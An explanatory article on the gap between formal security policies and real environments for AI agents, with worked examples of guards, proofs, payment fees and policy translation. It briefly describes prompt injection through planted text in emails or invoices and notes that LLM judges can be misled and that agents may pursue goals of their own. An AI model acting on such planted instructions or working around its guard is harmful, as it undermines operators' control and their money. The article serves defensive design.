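# The semantic gap in agent security: when a formal specification misdescribes the real environment

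## How a formal policy controls an AI agent

In agent security, the semantic gap is the difference between a formal specification and the real setting in which an AI agent acts. An AI agent is a language model in a software loop that lets it act through tools, such as those for paying an invoice, writing a file or sending an email. Its operators can route every such action through a small trusted program that checks it against formal rules and blocks it if it breaks them. They can also prove mathematically that this program never lets a forbidden action through, but the proof covers the setting only as someone has described it. If the description leaves out a bank fee, or the rules don't capture what the operator wanted, the agent can still do harm even when the program works correctly.

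Operators want such a program because they cannot rely on the model alone. Training makes a model more likely to follow instructions but does not guarantee that it will, and an attacker can redirect the agent by planting text in a web page or an email, a technique known as prompt injection. Researchers from Google, the University of California San Diego and five other organisations argue in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component that needs outside permission before it acts, just as an operating system treats an ordinary program. They grant that better-trained models stop many attacks, and that outside controls take engineering effort, slow the agent down and make it somewhat less useful. But they object to letting permission depend on how a model interprets a sentence. An outside check also works the same way whether a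 bad request comes from an attacker, a mistake or a goal of the model's own.

### The agent loop

An agent works in rounds. The software around the model gives the model the user's instruction and a record of what has happened so far, and the model answers with text. When that text names a tool and its arguments in an agreed format, the software treats the text as a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as a payment, a file write or a shell command. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the record and starts the next round.

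Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, write the choice of action as a function, aᵢ = Δ(u, sᵢ). Here u is the user's instruction, sᵢ is the state of affairs as the agent perceives it after i steps, and aᵢ is the next action. Each action produces an observation, from which the agent forms the next state, so that a whole run is a chain:

s₀ –a₀→ s₁ –a₁→ … –aₙ₋₁→ sₙ

The term "policy function" for the agent's Δ comes from machine learning. In security, a policy is the set of formal rules on what the agent may do.

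The model can only request a tool call, and the surrounding software has to run it. This lets another program, the guard, check each call against the policy before it runs. Security researchers have called such a program a reference monitor since the 1970s.

### One payment, from request to execution

Consider an agent that pays a company's suppliers. It has one tool, pay(supplier, amount), where the amount is a positive number of euros. The finance manager is willing to let it pay out 1,000 euros in total. The guard keeps a running total, called "spent", which starts at zero. In words, the policy is that the agent may make a payment only if the total, with this payment included, does not exceed 1,000 euros. As a formula:

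allow pay(supplier, amount) if and only if spent + amount ≤ 1000

The formula is of no use alone. "Spent" is a number in the guard's memory, and somebody has to state how a payment changes it. That statement belongs to the environment model, the formal description of the state, the tools' effects and the surrounding systems on which the guard relies. For the payment agent it can be a single line, in which spent′ stands for the total after the call:

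after pay(supplier, amount): spent′ = spent + amount

The policy and the environment model together make up the specification.

Suppose the agent reads an invoice from a paper merchant and requests pay(paper merchant, 600). The guard intercepts the call before it reaches the bank. It checks that the agent may use pay and that the arguments have the right form. It then reads the current total of 0 and finds that 0 + 600 is within the limit. Finally, it sets spent to 600, sends the order to the bank and returns the bank's reply to the agent.

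Next the agent requests pay(cleaning firm, 450). This would bring the total to 1,050, over the limit of 1,000, so the guard refuses. Nothing goes to the bank, spent stays at 600, and the agent receives the reason for the refusal as a tool result. It can then request 400 instead or tell the user that the remaining budget is too small. The guard does the same arithmetic whether the request came from a genuine invoice or a forged email.

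In this example a person wrote the inequality by hand. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, show how to derive it. The author of the rules states a condition C that must hold in every state, here spent ≤ 1000, and supplies a model D of what each tool can do, where D(s, s′) means that a call made in state s can lead to state s′. A call is admissible in state s when

(there is some s′ with D(s, s′)) and (for every s′ with D(s, s′), C(s′) holds).

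The second clause requires every outcome in the model to satisfy the condition. For the payment model, this is the rule above, spent + amount ≤ 1000. The first clause requires the model to list at least one outcome for the call. Without it, the second clause would be vacuously true when the model listed none, and the guard would allow a call whose effects nobody had described. Both clauses refer only to D, not to the bank, so any mistake in D is also a mistake in the check.

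### What the guard must cover, and what people must trust

A guard can check only the actions that pass through it. If the payment agent could also open a browser in which an accountant was still logged in to the bank, it could transfer money without any check. Complete mediation requires every access to a protected resource to go through the guard. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder for this principle. They usually meet the requirement by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer. The agent has no network access there, except to the company that runs its model if the rules allow that, and it can't access the guard's files, memory or passwords. For the payment agent, this means among other things that only the guard holds the bank credentials.

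The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for the whole system to be secure. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the operating system, the sandbox, the guard and the policy in this set. It leaves out the language model and most tools, except for any part of a tool that enforcement needs. For the payment agent, the trusted components would include the guard's code, the storage that holds "spent" and the operating system beneath them. Engineers try to keep the set small because a small program offers less to attack. They also have to assume that the agent may attack it, just as an operating system must cope with any request from a hostile program. Because the policy is a trusted component, a wrong formula can do as much damage as a bug in the guard.

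### Kinds of guard

The most familiar guards evaluate rules in a special-purpose language. In AgentSpec, Wang and colleagues' language, a rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. Their example is a request to send 100 dollars to "Bob", who may be the user's son or a new colleague of the same name. The rule makes the agent ask for confirmation before transferring money to anyone who is not a verified family member. The rule takes only a few lines, but it relies on a test called is_to_family_member, which somebody has to program and supply with accurate, current data.

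Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), comes from ordinary access control. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that a Cedar policy defines who can do what, on which target and under what conditions. Its designers modelled the language in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved important properties of the design, as *Cedar* (2024) describes. On 3 March 2026, AWS released a commercial service that applies Cedar to agents, announced in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each request against the customer's policies, which the customer can write in Cedar or in everyday language that the service converts to Cedar.

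Other guards track the data an agent handles. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that divides the work between two models. One model receives the user's trusted request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The other reads emails and web pages and has no tools. An interpreter runs the plan and tags each value with its source and the people who may read it. At every tool call, a policy written as a Python function uses those tags to allow or deny the call. For example, an account number from an emailed invoice would carry the email's tag, so a policy could block a payment to that account.

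CaMeL's policies check one call at a time, which makes some rules hard to express. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team whose agent must resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. Refusing individual calls cannot enforce this rule, because the agent breaks it by leaving out a step. Their extension therefore checks the whole plan before any tool runs and sends a faulty plan back to the model for repair.

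Another design, by Ciliberto and colleagues, requires the agent to prove that each call is admissible. A guard called the Airlock works out the statement to be proved and runs the call only if a small program accepts the agent's proof. Finding a proof may be hard, but checking one is easy, so the untrusted agent does the hard part. The design can also allow actions that a fixed rule would block. For example, with a budget of 2,000 euros for three hotel nights, a limit of 600 euros a night keeps the agent within budget but blocks a stay at 900, 500 and 500 euros, which totals 1,900. An agent could book that stay if it proved each booking admissible.

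Some developers instead ask a second language model to judge each call. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues against relying on this because there is no precise statement of which calls the judge will allow, so nothing can be proved about it, and because clever inputs can mislead it.

### Correct relative to the specification

The proof for the payment guard is short. The total starts at 0, which is within the limit. The guard allows a payment only if the new total is also within the limit, and refusing a payment leaves the total unchanged. So spent ≤ 1000 holds after any series of requests from any agent, even a hostile one. The guard is therefore correct relative to the specification, meaning that no call it allows can break the policy as long as calls have the effects described in the environment model.

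Definitions in the research literature have the same form. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), defines a plan π as a sequence of actions and writes π ⊨ φ when the resulting sequence of states and actions satisfies a formal property φ. Everything in that relation is a mathematical object, just as the payment theorem is about a number called "spent" and not about a bank account.

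The theorem does not address the semantic gap, which has two parts. One is the requirement gap, the difference between the formal policy and what the responsible people want. The finance manager presumably wanted the agent to pay real suppliers, but the formula puts no condition on the supplier, so a forged invoice for 900 euros passes. The policy can also be too strict. If she meant 1,000 euros a month, the guard will reject every honest invoice after the first 1,000 euros are spent, because the formula does not reset the limit each month.

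The model gap is the difference between the environment model and the real environment. If the bank charges 15 euros for each foreign transfer, then after ten such payments of 100 euros, "spent" is 1,000 but 1,150 euros have left the account. The guard added correctly, but the line spent′ = spent + amount was false as a description of what leaves the account. Someone can find this error by looking at the bank statement, whereas finding the first kind of error requires asking the manager. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, since a manager who has never thought about fees may have no settled view on whether the limit should include them.

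Ciliberto and colleagues name two conditions under which compliance with a formal policy ensures safety in the real world. The first, fidelity, is that the guard's recorded state continues to describe the world accurately. The second, adequacy, is that any world a compliant state accurately describes is safe in the intended sense.

### Other uses of the term

The phrase "semantic gap" is older than AI agents, and its meaning varies. In the early 2000s, researchers used it to describe a problem with running security services underneath virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run inside real ones. Such a service is hard for an intruder to reach, but it handles reads and writes of disk blocks, while the operating system works with files. To check that nobody has altered a file, the service must first work out which blocks make up that file.

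*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses "semantic gap" in a related and fairly narrow sense, for a mismatch between the level at which people state a policy and the level at which a guard can enforce it. Conventional computers have layers that suit different rules. The operating system controls which files a browser may write, and the browser controls which cookies go to which website, which the operating system has no information about. An agent turns a broad instruction directly into shell commands, web requests and clicks, without such layers. A rule against disclosing customer data is hard to apply because the guard receives a line of shell code and has to work out whether running it would disclose anything. Whoever translates the policy between levels can get it wrong, so the mismatch is one source of the wider gap between a specification and the real environment. Dantas and colleagues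 use "semantic gap" for an earlier step, where someone turns requirements in ordinary language into a formal property.

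## What a proof of enforcement shows and what it assumes

The proof for the payment guard covers only the number "spent". Ciliberto and colleagues prove a theorem that connects that number to the money in the bank account. The theorem needs premises about both the bank and the guard. A mistake in a specification usually makes one particular premise false, so the theorem also helps to diagnose the mistake.

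### From a compliant record to a safe world

The theorem distinguishes the world from the guard's record of it. A world, w, is a complete configuration of the systems that matter, including their history. For the payment agent, it contains every order the bank has received, every charge on the account and every invoice. A state, s, is what the guard records, which here is only the number "spent". Three statements refer to them:

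- C(s) is the policy, a condition on the record: spent ≤ 1000.
- Safe(w) is the intended protection, a condition on the world: charged ≤ 1000, where "charged" is the total that the bank has taken from the account for the agent's payments.
- ρ(w, s), the correspondence, means that s is a valid description of w: charged ≤ spent.

The correspondence is an inequality because a description may be wrong in the safe direction. If the guard has recorded a payment of 600 euros that the bank has not yet processed, "spent" is 600 and "charged" is 0, but the record is still valid.

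**Coverage** is an assumption about the environment model, D. Let E(s, s′) mean that a call made in state s can lead to state s′ in reality, whereas D(s, s′) means only that the model lists this outcome. Coverage requires, for every call that the model admits in s,

E(s, s′) ⟹ D(s, s′)

where ⟹ stands for "implies". The model may list outcomes that never occur, but it must not miss one that can. The outcomes include states halfway through a call and changes that the agent did not cause, such as a price that moves while a booking is under way.

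**Fidelity** concerns the world and the record together. Let Ê(w, s, w′, s′) mean that a call that begins in world w with record s can lead to world w′ and record s′. Fidelity requires, again for every call that the model admits,

ρ(w, s) and Ê(w, s, w′, s′) ⟹ ρ(w′, s′)

If the record is a valid description when the call begins, it stays valid throughout the call. The record must also be valid when the guard starts running.

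**Adequacy** connects the policy to the protection:

ρ(w, s) and C(s) ⟹ Safe(w)

If a record is compliant and validly describes a world, that world must be safe. For the payment agent, this holds because charged ≤ spent and spent ≤ 1000 together imply charged ≤ 1000.

The other premises concern the guard. Its checker must accept only valid proofs, or apply the rule correctly if the guard uses a fixed rule. The guard must start in a state that satisfies the policy, and anything it does on its own between calls must also satisfy the policy. It must run calls one at a time, and each call it runs must be exactly the one it checked. The result holds for every agent, however hostile, only if the agent has no way to act except through the guard.

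### The proof of the theorem

Under these premises, Safe(w) holds at every instant from the moment the guard starts until it closes the session, whatever the agent requests. The proof is an induction over calls:

1. At the start, the record satisfies the policy and describes the world, so C(s) and ρ(w, s) both hold.
2. Suppose both hold when a call begins. The guard runs the call only if it is admissible, which means that C(s′) holds for every s′ with D(s, s′).
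3. By coverage, every state s′ that really arises during the call is one of those that the model lists. So C(s′) holds at every moment of the call.
4. By fidelity, ρ(w′, s′) also holds at every moment of the call.
5. The next call begins in the state in which this one ended, and the guard's own actions in between meet the same conditions. Steps 2 to 4 therefore apply again, and C and ρ hold throughout the session.
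6. By adequacy, a world that a compliant record describes is safe. So Safe(w) holds throughout as well.

While the agent works, the guard carries out only the check in step 2. It doesn't test coverage, fidelity or adequacy, which someone has to establish beforehand. Lean has checked the proofs that Ciliberto and colleagues published with their paper, so an error in the induction is unlikely. Any doubt about a real deployment should therefore be about whether the premises hold.

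The theorem does not guarantee that the agent gets anything done. It would hold even if the guard refused every call or the agent never found an acceptable proof.

### Ten payments and a fee

Suppose the bank adds a fee of 3 per cent to every payment, but the model still has the line spent′ = spent + amount. The agent requests ten payments of 100 euros. Before the tenth, "spent" is 900, and 900 + 100 is within the limit, so the guard allows the payment. Every check has passed and "spent" is 1,000, but the bank has taken 10 × 103 = 1,030 euros.

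Coverage holds because "spent" is the guard's own number and rises by exactly 100 with each payment, as the model predicts. Adequacy holds too, since charged ≤ spent and spent ≤ 1000 still imply charged ≤ 1000. Fidelity fails at the first payment, when "charged" is 103 and "spent" is 100. After nine payments the bank has taken 927 euros, which is still within the limit, so the harm comes only with the tenth. Comparing the bank statement with the guard's record after the first payment would have revealed the error when it was 3 euros.

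To repair the model, its author changes one line:

after pay(supplier, amount): spent′ = spent + 1.03 × amount

The policy is unchanged, but the test that the guard derives from the policy and the model becomes spent + 1.03 × amount ≤ 1000. After nine payments, "spent" is 927. A tenth payment would bring the total to 1,030, so the guard blocks it. The agent could still pay a bill of 70 euros, which would cost 72.10 and bring the total to 999.10.

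The same missing fee has a different effect if the guard reads its total from the bank after each payment. The record is accurate, but coverage fails because the reading after the first payment is 103 and the model lists only 100. After nine payments the reading is 927, and the guard correctly refuses another 100 euros. It would allow 73, however, since 927 + 73 = 1000. The bank would then take 75.19, bringing the total to 1,002.19. This breach is smaller, and it appears in the guard's record at the next reading, which would not happen if the guard only added up its own orders.

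The repaired line is right only while the fee is 3 per cent. Ciliberto and colleagues work through a design that does not depend on predicting the fee. The guard pays with instructions that carry a maximum amount, such as single-use virtual cards, and the payment provider must not let charges exceed that maximum, fees included. For each instruction j, the correspondence becomes a chain of two inequalities:

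charged under j ≤ limit issued for j ≤ limit recorded for j

Adding these up over all instructions gives charged ≤ spent, where "spent" is now the sum of the recorded limits. The left-hand inequality depends on the provider keeping its word. The right-hand one depends on the guard, which must record each limit before it asks the provider to issue the instruction. A merchant can charge a card as soon as the card exists, so if the guard waited for a receipt before recording the limit, the company could owe money that no record covered until the receipt arrived. The guard also keeps the entry when a request times out, because the provider may have issued the instruction anyway.

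With this design, a rise in the fee from 3 to 4 per cent can make a payment fail but cannot take the total past 1,000 euros. The protection continues after the guard shuts down, because the recorded limits already cover any charges that arrive late. All of this depends on the provider's promise to keep charges within the limits. If the provider lets charges exceed a limit by some tolerance, the guard must record the limit plus the tolerance.

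### A faithful record and an incomplete policy

Now suppose that the record is accurate, fees included. The paper merchant emails an invoice for 400 euros and sends the same invoice again a week later as a reminder. The agent pays it both times. The bank takes 824 euros including fees, which is within the 1,000-euro limit. But the manager also intended that the agent pay no invoice twice. The record describes the world correctly and satisfies the policy, yet the world is not safe, so adequacy fails.

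A stricter limit would not solve this, because a record of 824 euros is a valid description both of a world in which the agent paid two separate invoices and of one in which it paid the same invoice twice. Any condition on that single number must allow both or forbid both. The guard therefore has to record more. The tool becomes pay(supplier, amount, invoice number), and the policy forbids repeating an invoice number. This restores adequacy but requires a new fidelity assumption, that two different numbers always stand for two different debts. The assumption is false if a merchant gives each reminder a new number.

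Unlike fidelity, people can check adequacy without examining the real bank, because it is a mathematical statement once ρ, C and Safe are written down. Anyone who tried to prove adequacy for the original policy would get stuck, and would find the duplicate invoice by working out why. But this would happen only if the definition of Safe mentioned duplicates.

Suppose finally that the manager also wanted the agent to pay only for goods that had arrived, but nobody wrote this into Safe. The agent pays 500 euros for chairs that the supplier never delivers. Every premise of the theorem is true, and so is its conclusion, because the bank took less than 1,000 euros and the agent paid no invoice twice. The company has still lost 500 euros, although no step in the proof is faulty. Ciliberto and colleagues give a similar example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching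 dates and destinations, so an agent could satisfy it by booking a trip that nobody can take.

Failures of coverage and fidelity belong to the model gap. An inadequate policy and an incomplete Safe both belong to the requirement gap. Of these two, a proof attempt can expose only the inadequate policy, but a concrete case such as the chairs can help the manager notice what Safe leaves out.

### Earlier forms of the argument

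The distinction is much older than AI agents. De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) opened an attack on program verification with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser: if someone offers a precise definition of correctness meant to match a vague intuition, how will they show that it does?

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) begins with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which its designers had not foreseen. Smith argued that a proof of correctness would not have prevented the alarm, because such a proof relates a program to its designers' model, which did not include the moon.

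Smith argued that a model has to leave things out, or it would be too complicated to use, but that actions take place in the world, which includes everything the model omitted. For example, cyclists also stop at traffic lights that detect cars by their metal, but bicycles often contain too little metal to trigger them. Smith noted that logicians had a precise theory of how descriptions relate to models, but that nobody had a theory of how models relate to the world.

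The theorem on world safety does not supply one, because its w is also a mathematical object and "charged" is a quantity in a formal definition. Somebody still has to judge whether that quantity matches what the bank does. The theorem does make this judgement precise, because it specifies which inequality has to hold and when.

Smith also saw the problem with Safe. He imagined a chain that starts with people who want peace and passes through a president, a defence department, weapons designers and computer companies. It ends with a technician who has to write a program that responds to the difference between a two-volt and a four-volt signal. The program may do exactly what the technician intended, and Smith asked whose intention should count.

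Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave turned these concerns into a method for software engineers. Zave recounts that they wanted to understand what requirements were before trying to write formal specifications. They published a worked example in 1995 and the general framework, "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", in 1997. They divide a problem into the machine, which the engineers will build, and the environment, the part of the real world that matters to the project. A requirement describes the environment and not the machine. The central relation has the form

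domain knowledge and specification ⟹ requirement

"Specification" has a narrower meaning here than in agent security. It covers only what the machine must do, and facts about the environment are treated separately as domain knowledge. For the payment agent, the requirement is that no more than 1,000 euros leave the account. The specification is that the guard sends orders for no more than 1,000 euros in total, and the domain knowledge is that the bank takes exactly the amount in each order. The fee makes the domain knowledge false but doesn't affect the specification.

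Engineers call this reasoning a satisfaction argument, and in *From Worlds to Machines* van Lamsweerde credits Jackson with foundational contributions to its use. Ciliberto and colleagues present fidelity and adequacy as an argument of the same kind. They also account for time, so that the protection holds during a call and not only at its end, and they allow for a hostile agent.

Jackson and Zave also asked engineers to write down what their symbols mean. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary that draws on the 1997 paper, defines a designation as an informal description of the meaning of a basic formal term that refers to the environment. A designation for "charged" might read "all money that the bank takes from the company's account because of a payment by the agent, including fees and currency conversion". An engineer who has to write this is likely to think of fees. But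 a computer can't check that the formal term matches the description, because the description is informal.

### Can anyone certify that the gaps are closed?

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that engineers generally cannot certify that a specification is missing nothing, however much they improve it. They write about software that AI agents produce, but their framework has the same two gaps, the requirement gap and the model gap, and applies just as well to a guard and its policy. They hold that a person's intent has no authoritative written form. Any statement of it, including a formula such as Safe, is already part of the requirements and may be wrong.

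For the requirement gap, the argument runs as follows:

1. To certify that the gap is closed, someone would have to show that the requirements permit exactly the behaviour that the responsible people would accept, in every relevant situation.
2. They could try to record those people's verdict on every possible run of the program. But part of what people want is tacit, and they can judge a concrete case more easily than they can state the rule behind it.
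3. People also find out what they want by seeing results. A manager may realise that large refunds need human approval only after an agent has issued its first four-figure refund.
4. Even if nobody ever changed their mind, a list of all possible runs would require a description of every condition that could matter, and so a closed model gap.
5. The alternative is a substitute that predicts the verdicts. If developers train it on past verdicts, it may agree with all of them and still go wrong on a new case. If they write it as formal rules, the rules must reproduce how people use tacit knowledge and revise their views, which remains an unsolved problem.

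For the model gap, it runs:

1. To certify that the gap is closed, someone would have to show that the model includes every condition in the real world that could affect whether the program does what people want.
2. This is a claim about what the model leaves out, so nobody can establish it by reasoning within the model.
3. Adding detail produces a larger model, about which the same question arises. Even a formal description of the whole deployment would be another model.
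4. Testing the program in the real world avoids the model, but many conditions are too numerous, slow, costly or dangerous to try, such as a large outage. Others do not exist yet when the tests take place.
5. The world keeps changing, and the program itself may change how people and other systems behave. A model that is good enough today may not be tomorrow.

This is an argument by elimination, not a mathematical proof of impossibility, and its premises are not equally strong. The second premise about the model gap is hard to dispute. It is Smith's point again, and it would hold even if the world never changed. The case about the requirement gap is weaker because it assumes that recording verdicts and predicting them are the only options, and it relies partly on the limits of current technology. The argument shows only that nobody could certify that a policy matches the manager's wishes,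 and a policy may still match them perfectly.

In the first premise about the requirement gap, Krentsel and colleagues ask for an exact match between permitted and acceptable behaviour, which is stricter than an operator needs for safety. The theorem on world safety works in one direction only, so it still holds if the policy forbids acceptable payments, the model lists outcomes that never happen, or the record overstates what the bank has charged. An operator who doesn't know the exact fee can assume 10 per cent. As long as the real fee is lower, this leaves some of the budget unused but doesn't weaken the protection. Such caution makes the premises easier to satisfy, but the argument still applies because the operator must show that none of the permitted actions is harmful.

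Krentsel and colleagues allow an exception for problems with fixed boundaries. Their example is an 8-bit adder, a circuit that takes two whole numbers x and y from 0 to 255 and must return (x + y) mod 256. The model can contain all 256 × 256 = 65,536 input pairs. If the people responsible want only this property, the formula states it exactly, and someone can certify that both gaps are closed. The certificate would not cover the circuit's speed, power consumption or behaviour in heat, each of which would need further requirements and a larger model. Checking a mathematical proof is similar because nothing outside the formal system is relevant, although someone may still have translated an informal conjecture into the wrong formula.

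Parts of the payment agent are much like the adder. For example, "the guard never sends orders for more than 1,000 euros in total" is a claim about numbers inside one program. "No more than 1,000 euros leave the account" also depends on the bank, and "the agent spends the company's money sensibly" depends on everything the manager might care about. It is easier to be certain of the narrower claims, but the manager has less reason to care about them for their own sake.

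### What a proof is still worth

A proof about a specification may seem worthless if nobody can certify that the specification matches reality. Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, comes close to this view in a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, where she writes that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". She also blames unsafe requirements there for virtually all accidents involving software. If she is right, proofs remove a kind of error that seldom causes accidents.

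Krentsel and colleagues describe a third gap, the evaluation gap, which opens when a test suite or reviewer accepts a program that breaks its stated requirements in some situation the model includes. For fixed requirements and a fixed model, a sound proof closes this gap completely, provided the proof checker is correct. Suppose the payment guard handles two requests at the same moment, each for 600 euros. Both checks read a total of 0 and pass, so the guard sends orders for 1,200 euros. The specification forbids this, but a test suite that sends one request after another would never reveal the error. A proof has to cover every possible timing, so whoever attempts it will either find the error or have to state as a premise that the guard runs one call at a time.

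Proof matters more when the program faces an agent that may try thousands of requests, because a rare combination of circumstances may well occur over that many attempts. It has also become practical for larger programs. In 1985 Smith pointed out that verification had reached programs of a few hundred lines at most, while the planned American missile defence system would need at least ten million. Researchers have since proved the correctness of real systems, including the operating-system kernel seL4 and the IronFleet project, both cited by Krentsel and colleagues. These proofs weaken Smith's objection about size but not his objection about models.

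A proof also identifies the assumptions it does not establish. For the payment agent with virtual cards, these include that the checker is correct, that the bank credentials are kept safe and that the provider enforces its card limits. Each assumption needs its own kind of evidence, and the people involved can record who is responsible for it. If the provider announces that it will now let charges exceed a card's limit by some amount, the operator can tell which assumption is now false and which protection depends on it. This would be much harder to work out from a long series of successful tests alone.

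Some entries on such a list are more useful than others. The single entry "Charges never exceed the recorded limits" would be false whether the excess came from a fee, a currency conversion or a fraudulent merchant, so an accountant can test it against the bank statement without having thought of any of these causes. "Safe contains everything the manager wants" also belongs on the list, but it gives the accountant nothing to compare, and Leveson's complaint about requirements applies fully to it.

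People can also misread a proof. Krentsel and colleagues warn that a sound proof based on wrong requirements or a wrong model "certifies the wrong thing, persuasively". They add that developers often formalise only part of a problem to keep the proof manageable, so the theorem may cover less than customers are told. A vendor who describes the payment agent as "mathematically proven safe" invites this mistake. An accurate claim would be that the agent cannot cause charges of more than 1,000 euros as long as the guard runs as designed, only the guard can issue payment instructions, and the provider enforces the limits in those instructions.

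## Turning written rules into formal rules

A guard can enforce only a formal policy, but most organisations keep their rules in ordinary language, in a staff handbook, a regulation or the instructions that a developer gives an agent. Translating these rules into a formal policy used to require a specialist in formal languages. Operators can now give the job to a language model, which is called autoformalisation. Dantas and colleagues conclude from their survey that specification is the bottleneck in making agents safe.

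### Why ordinary rules are hard to translate

Everyday instructions often leave open which action they refer to. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, gives the example "Notify the customer", which could mean drafting a message, sending it, logging a note or asking someone for approval. An employee works out the right meaning from the situation and office habits. A formal rule has to name one tool and its arguments, so the translator has to choose one meaning, even though the text may not show which is right.

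Other rules depend on words that nobody has defined. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the examples "do not share sensitive data" and "do not take harmful actions". A formal rule can include a symbol sensitive(x), but someone has to program the test for it, as with AgentSpec's is_to_family_member. The right answer also depends on context. For example, a doctor's phone number is public on a clinic's website but may be private in a patient's file.

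Written rules also omit exceptions that their writers consider obvious. A company may let an employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but forbid her to do both for the same payment. Armesto and Kolb use this case to show that permission for each step is not permission for the sequence. A translator who formalises the rules one at a time can get both permissions right and still miss the prohibition, especially if nobody wrote it down.

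Finally, the rules can change while the agent works. A phone app has a fairly fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts this with agents, whose users set a new task in each conversation and often refine it along the way. A user who asks for a summary of some invoices may then add "and pay the overdue ones". The second request needs permissions that would have been excessive for the first, so a person or program must revise the policy mid-task. An attacker may try to trigger the same revision by planting an instruction in one of the invoices.

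### One sentence and three formal rules

Suppose a shop tells its customer service agent: "Refund only recent orders unless a manager agrees." The agent has a tool refund(o, a), which pays back a euros for order o. The shop's returns page mentions 30 days, so the translator uses that number for "recent". Here are three possible translations, each giving the condition under which the guard allows the call:

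- Rule 1: today − ordered(o) ≤ 30 or approved_order(o)
- Rule 2: today − delivered(o) ≤ 30 or approved_order(o)
- Rule 3: today − ordered(o) ≤ 30 or approved_customer(customer(o))

Rules 1 and 2 differ on whether the 30 days start at the order or the delivery. Rule 3 differs on what the manager has to approve. The test approved_order(o) is true if a manager has approved a refund for this order, while approved_customer is true if a manager has approved any refund for this customer during the conversation. All three rules parse and use existing fields with the right types.

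On 10 June, a customer asks for an 80-euro refund on a lamp. She ordered it on 1 May, 40 days ago, and received it on 21 May, 20 days ago. Earlier in the conversation, a manager approved a refund for her rug. Rule 1 blocks the lamp refund because the order is too old and the approval was for a different item. Rule 2 allows it because the delivery was recent, and Rule 3 allows it because the manager approved the rug refund. She then asks for a refund on a coat that arrived in March. Rule 2 blocks this one because the delivery is too old, but Rule 3 still allows it because of the rug approval.

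| Request on 10 June | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 euros for the lamp, ordered 40 days ago and delivered 20 days ago | block | allow | allow |
| 120 euros for the coat, delivered in March | block | block | allow |
| 800 euros for a kettle that cost 40 euros and arrived last week | allow | allow | allow |

The third request reveals a mistake that all three rules share. The shop's sentence requires a recent order or a manager's agreement for a refund, but it doesn't make every refund that meets this condition acceptable at any amount. The translator turned a necessary condition into a sufficient one. Comparing the three rules would never reveal this, because they all give the same result for the kettle.

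### When does a policy match its text?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a criterion for a correct translation, which it calls mutual entailment. The text N and the formal policy P must agree on every decision in every state that the deployment can reach. In symbols, for every reachable state s and every tool call a:

N permits a in s ⟺ P permits a in s

The condition is an "if and only if", and each direction rules out a different kind of error. If P permits a call that N forbids, the guard allows something the text prohibits, as happens with the coat under Rule 3. If N permits a call that P forbids, the guard blocks legitimate work, and its operator may well switch it off.

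Mutual entailment compares the policy with the text, not with what the shop wants. If the text doesn't mention amounts, a perfect translation won't either. The criterion therefore covers only part of the requirement gap, and adequacy has to be assessed separately.

Nobody can check the criterion directly. The right-hand side is a computation, but the left-hand side requires interpreting English, which is ambiguous at every level. A person or a language model can judge whether the text permits the refund for the lamp, but either may be wrong, and competent judges may disagree. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that any automatic test of mutual entailment will be probabilistic, and it divides the remaining work into three open research problems.

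Grounding means fixing the vocabulary before asking whether the policy matches the text. For the shop, somebody must decide what "recent" means, who is a manager and what counts as agreement. For other agents, the vocabulary must cover every possible action, and somebody must decide which data are sensitive and which websites are trusted. Until then, the question of whether Rule 1 or Rule 2 matches the text has no answer.

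Even with a fixed vocabulary, a judge comparing a written rule with its formal version may misread a long sentence with nested exceptions. To make checking easier, a system could require rule writers to fill in a form with fields for the time limit, the starting date and the approver, or it could allow only simple kinds of formula. Researchers do not yet know whether such restrictions would make the comparison reliable enough to support a meaningful guarantee.

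The third problem, synthesis, is to build a translator with a bound on how far the policy it produces can differ from the text. The translator should also update the policy as the task changes, without starting again. Existing systems typically call a language model once and don't validate its output, so they provide no such bound.

### Valid syntax and wrong meaning

A program can check syntax, so a translator can fix most syntax errors by retrying. Mistakes in meaning are much harder to detect. Dantas and colleagues found that leading language models produced well-formed formulas more than 90 per cent of the time when translating into linear temporal logic, a language for rules about the order of events, but the formulas often failed to express the intended property.

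The most widely quoted numbers concern the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which programmers use to describe a planning task to a computer by listing the objects, the starting situation and the goal. Dantas and colleagues report that only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations into PDDL had the right meaning. They took both figures from an earlier survey, which cites a benchmark called Planetarium. The lower figure is for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, without examples or extra training. It produced valid PDDL in 96.1 per cent of cases, so about three in four of its valid translations had the wrong meaning. The higher figure is for the best model given extra training on the task.

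Planetarium counts a translation as correct if a program finds it equivalent to a reference answer. This is stricter and more informative than checking whether a planner can find some plan, since a planner can often solve a mistranslated problem. Planetarium's figures are good evidence that valid syntax is a weak sign of correct meaning. However, they describe models far weaker than those of 2026 and cover starting situations and goals, not permissions, so they are a poor guide to how often a current model would mistranslate a refund policy.

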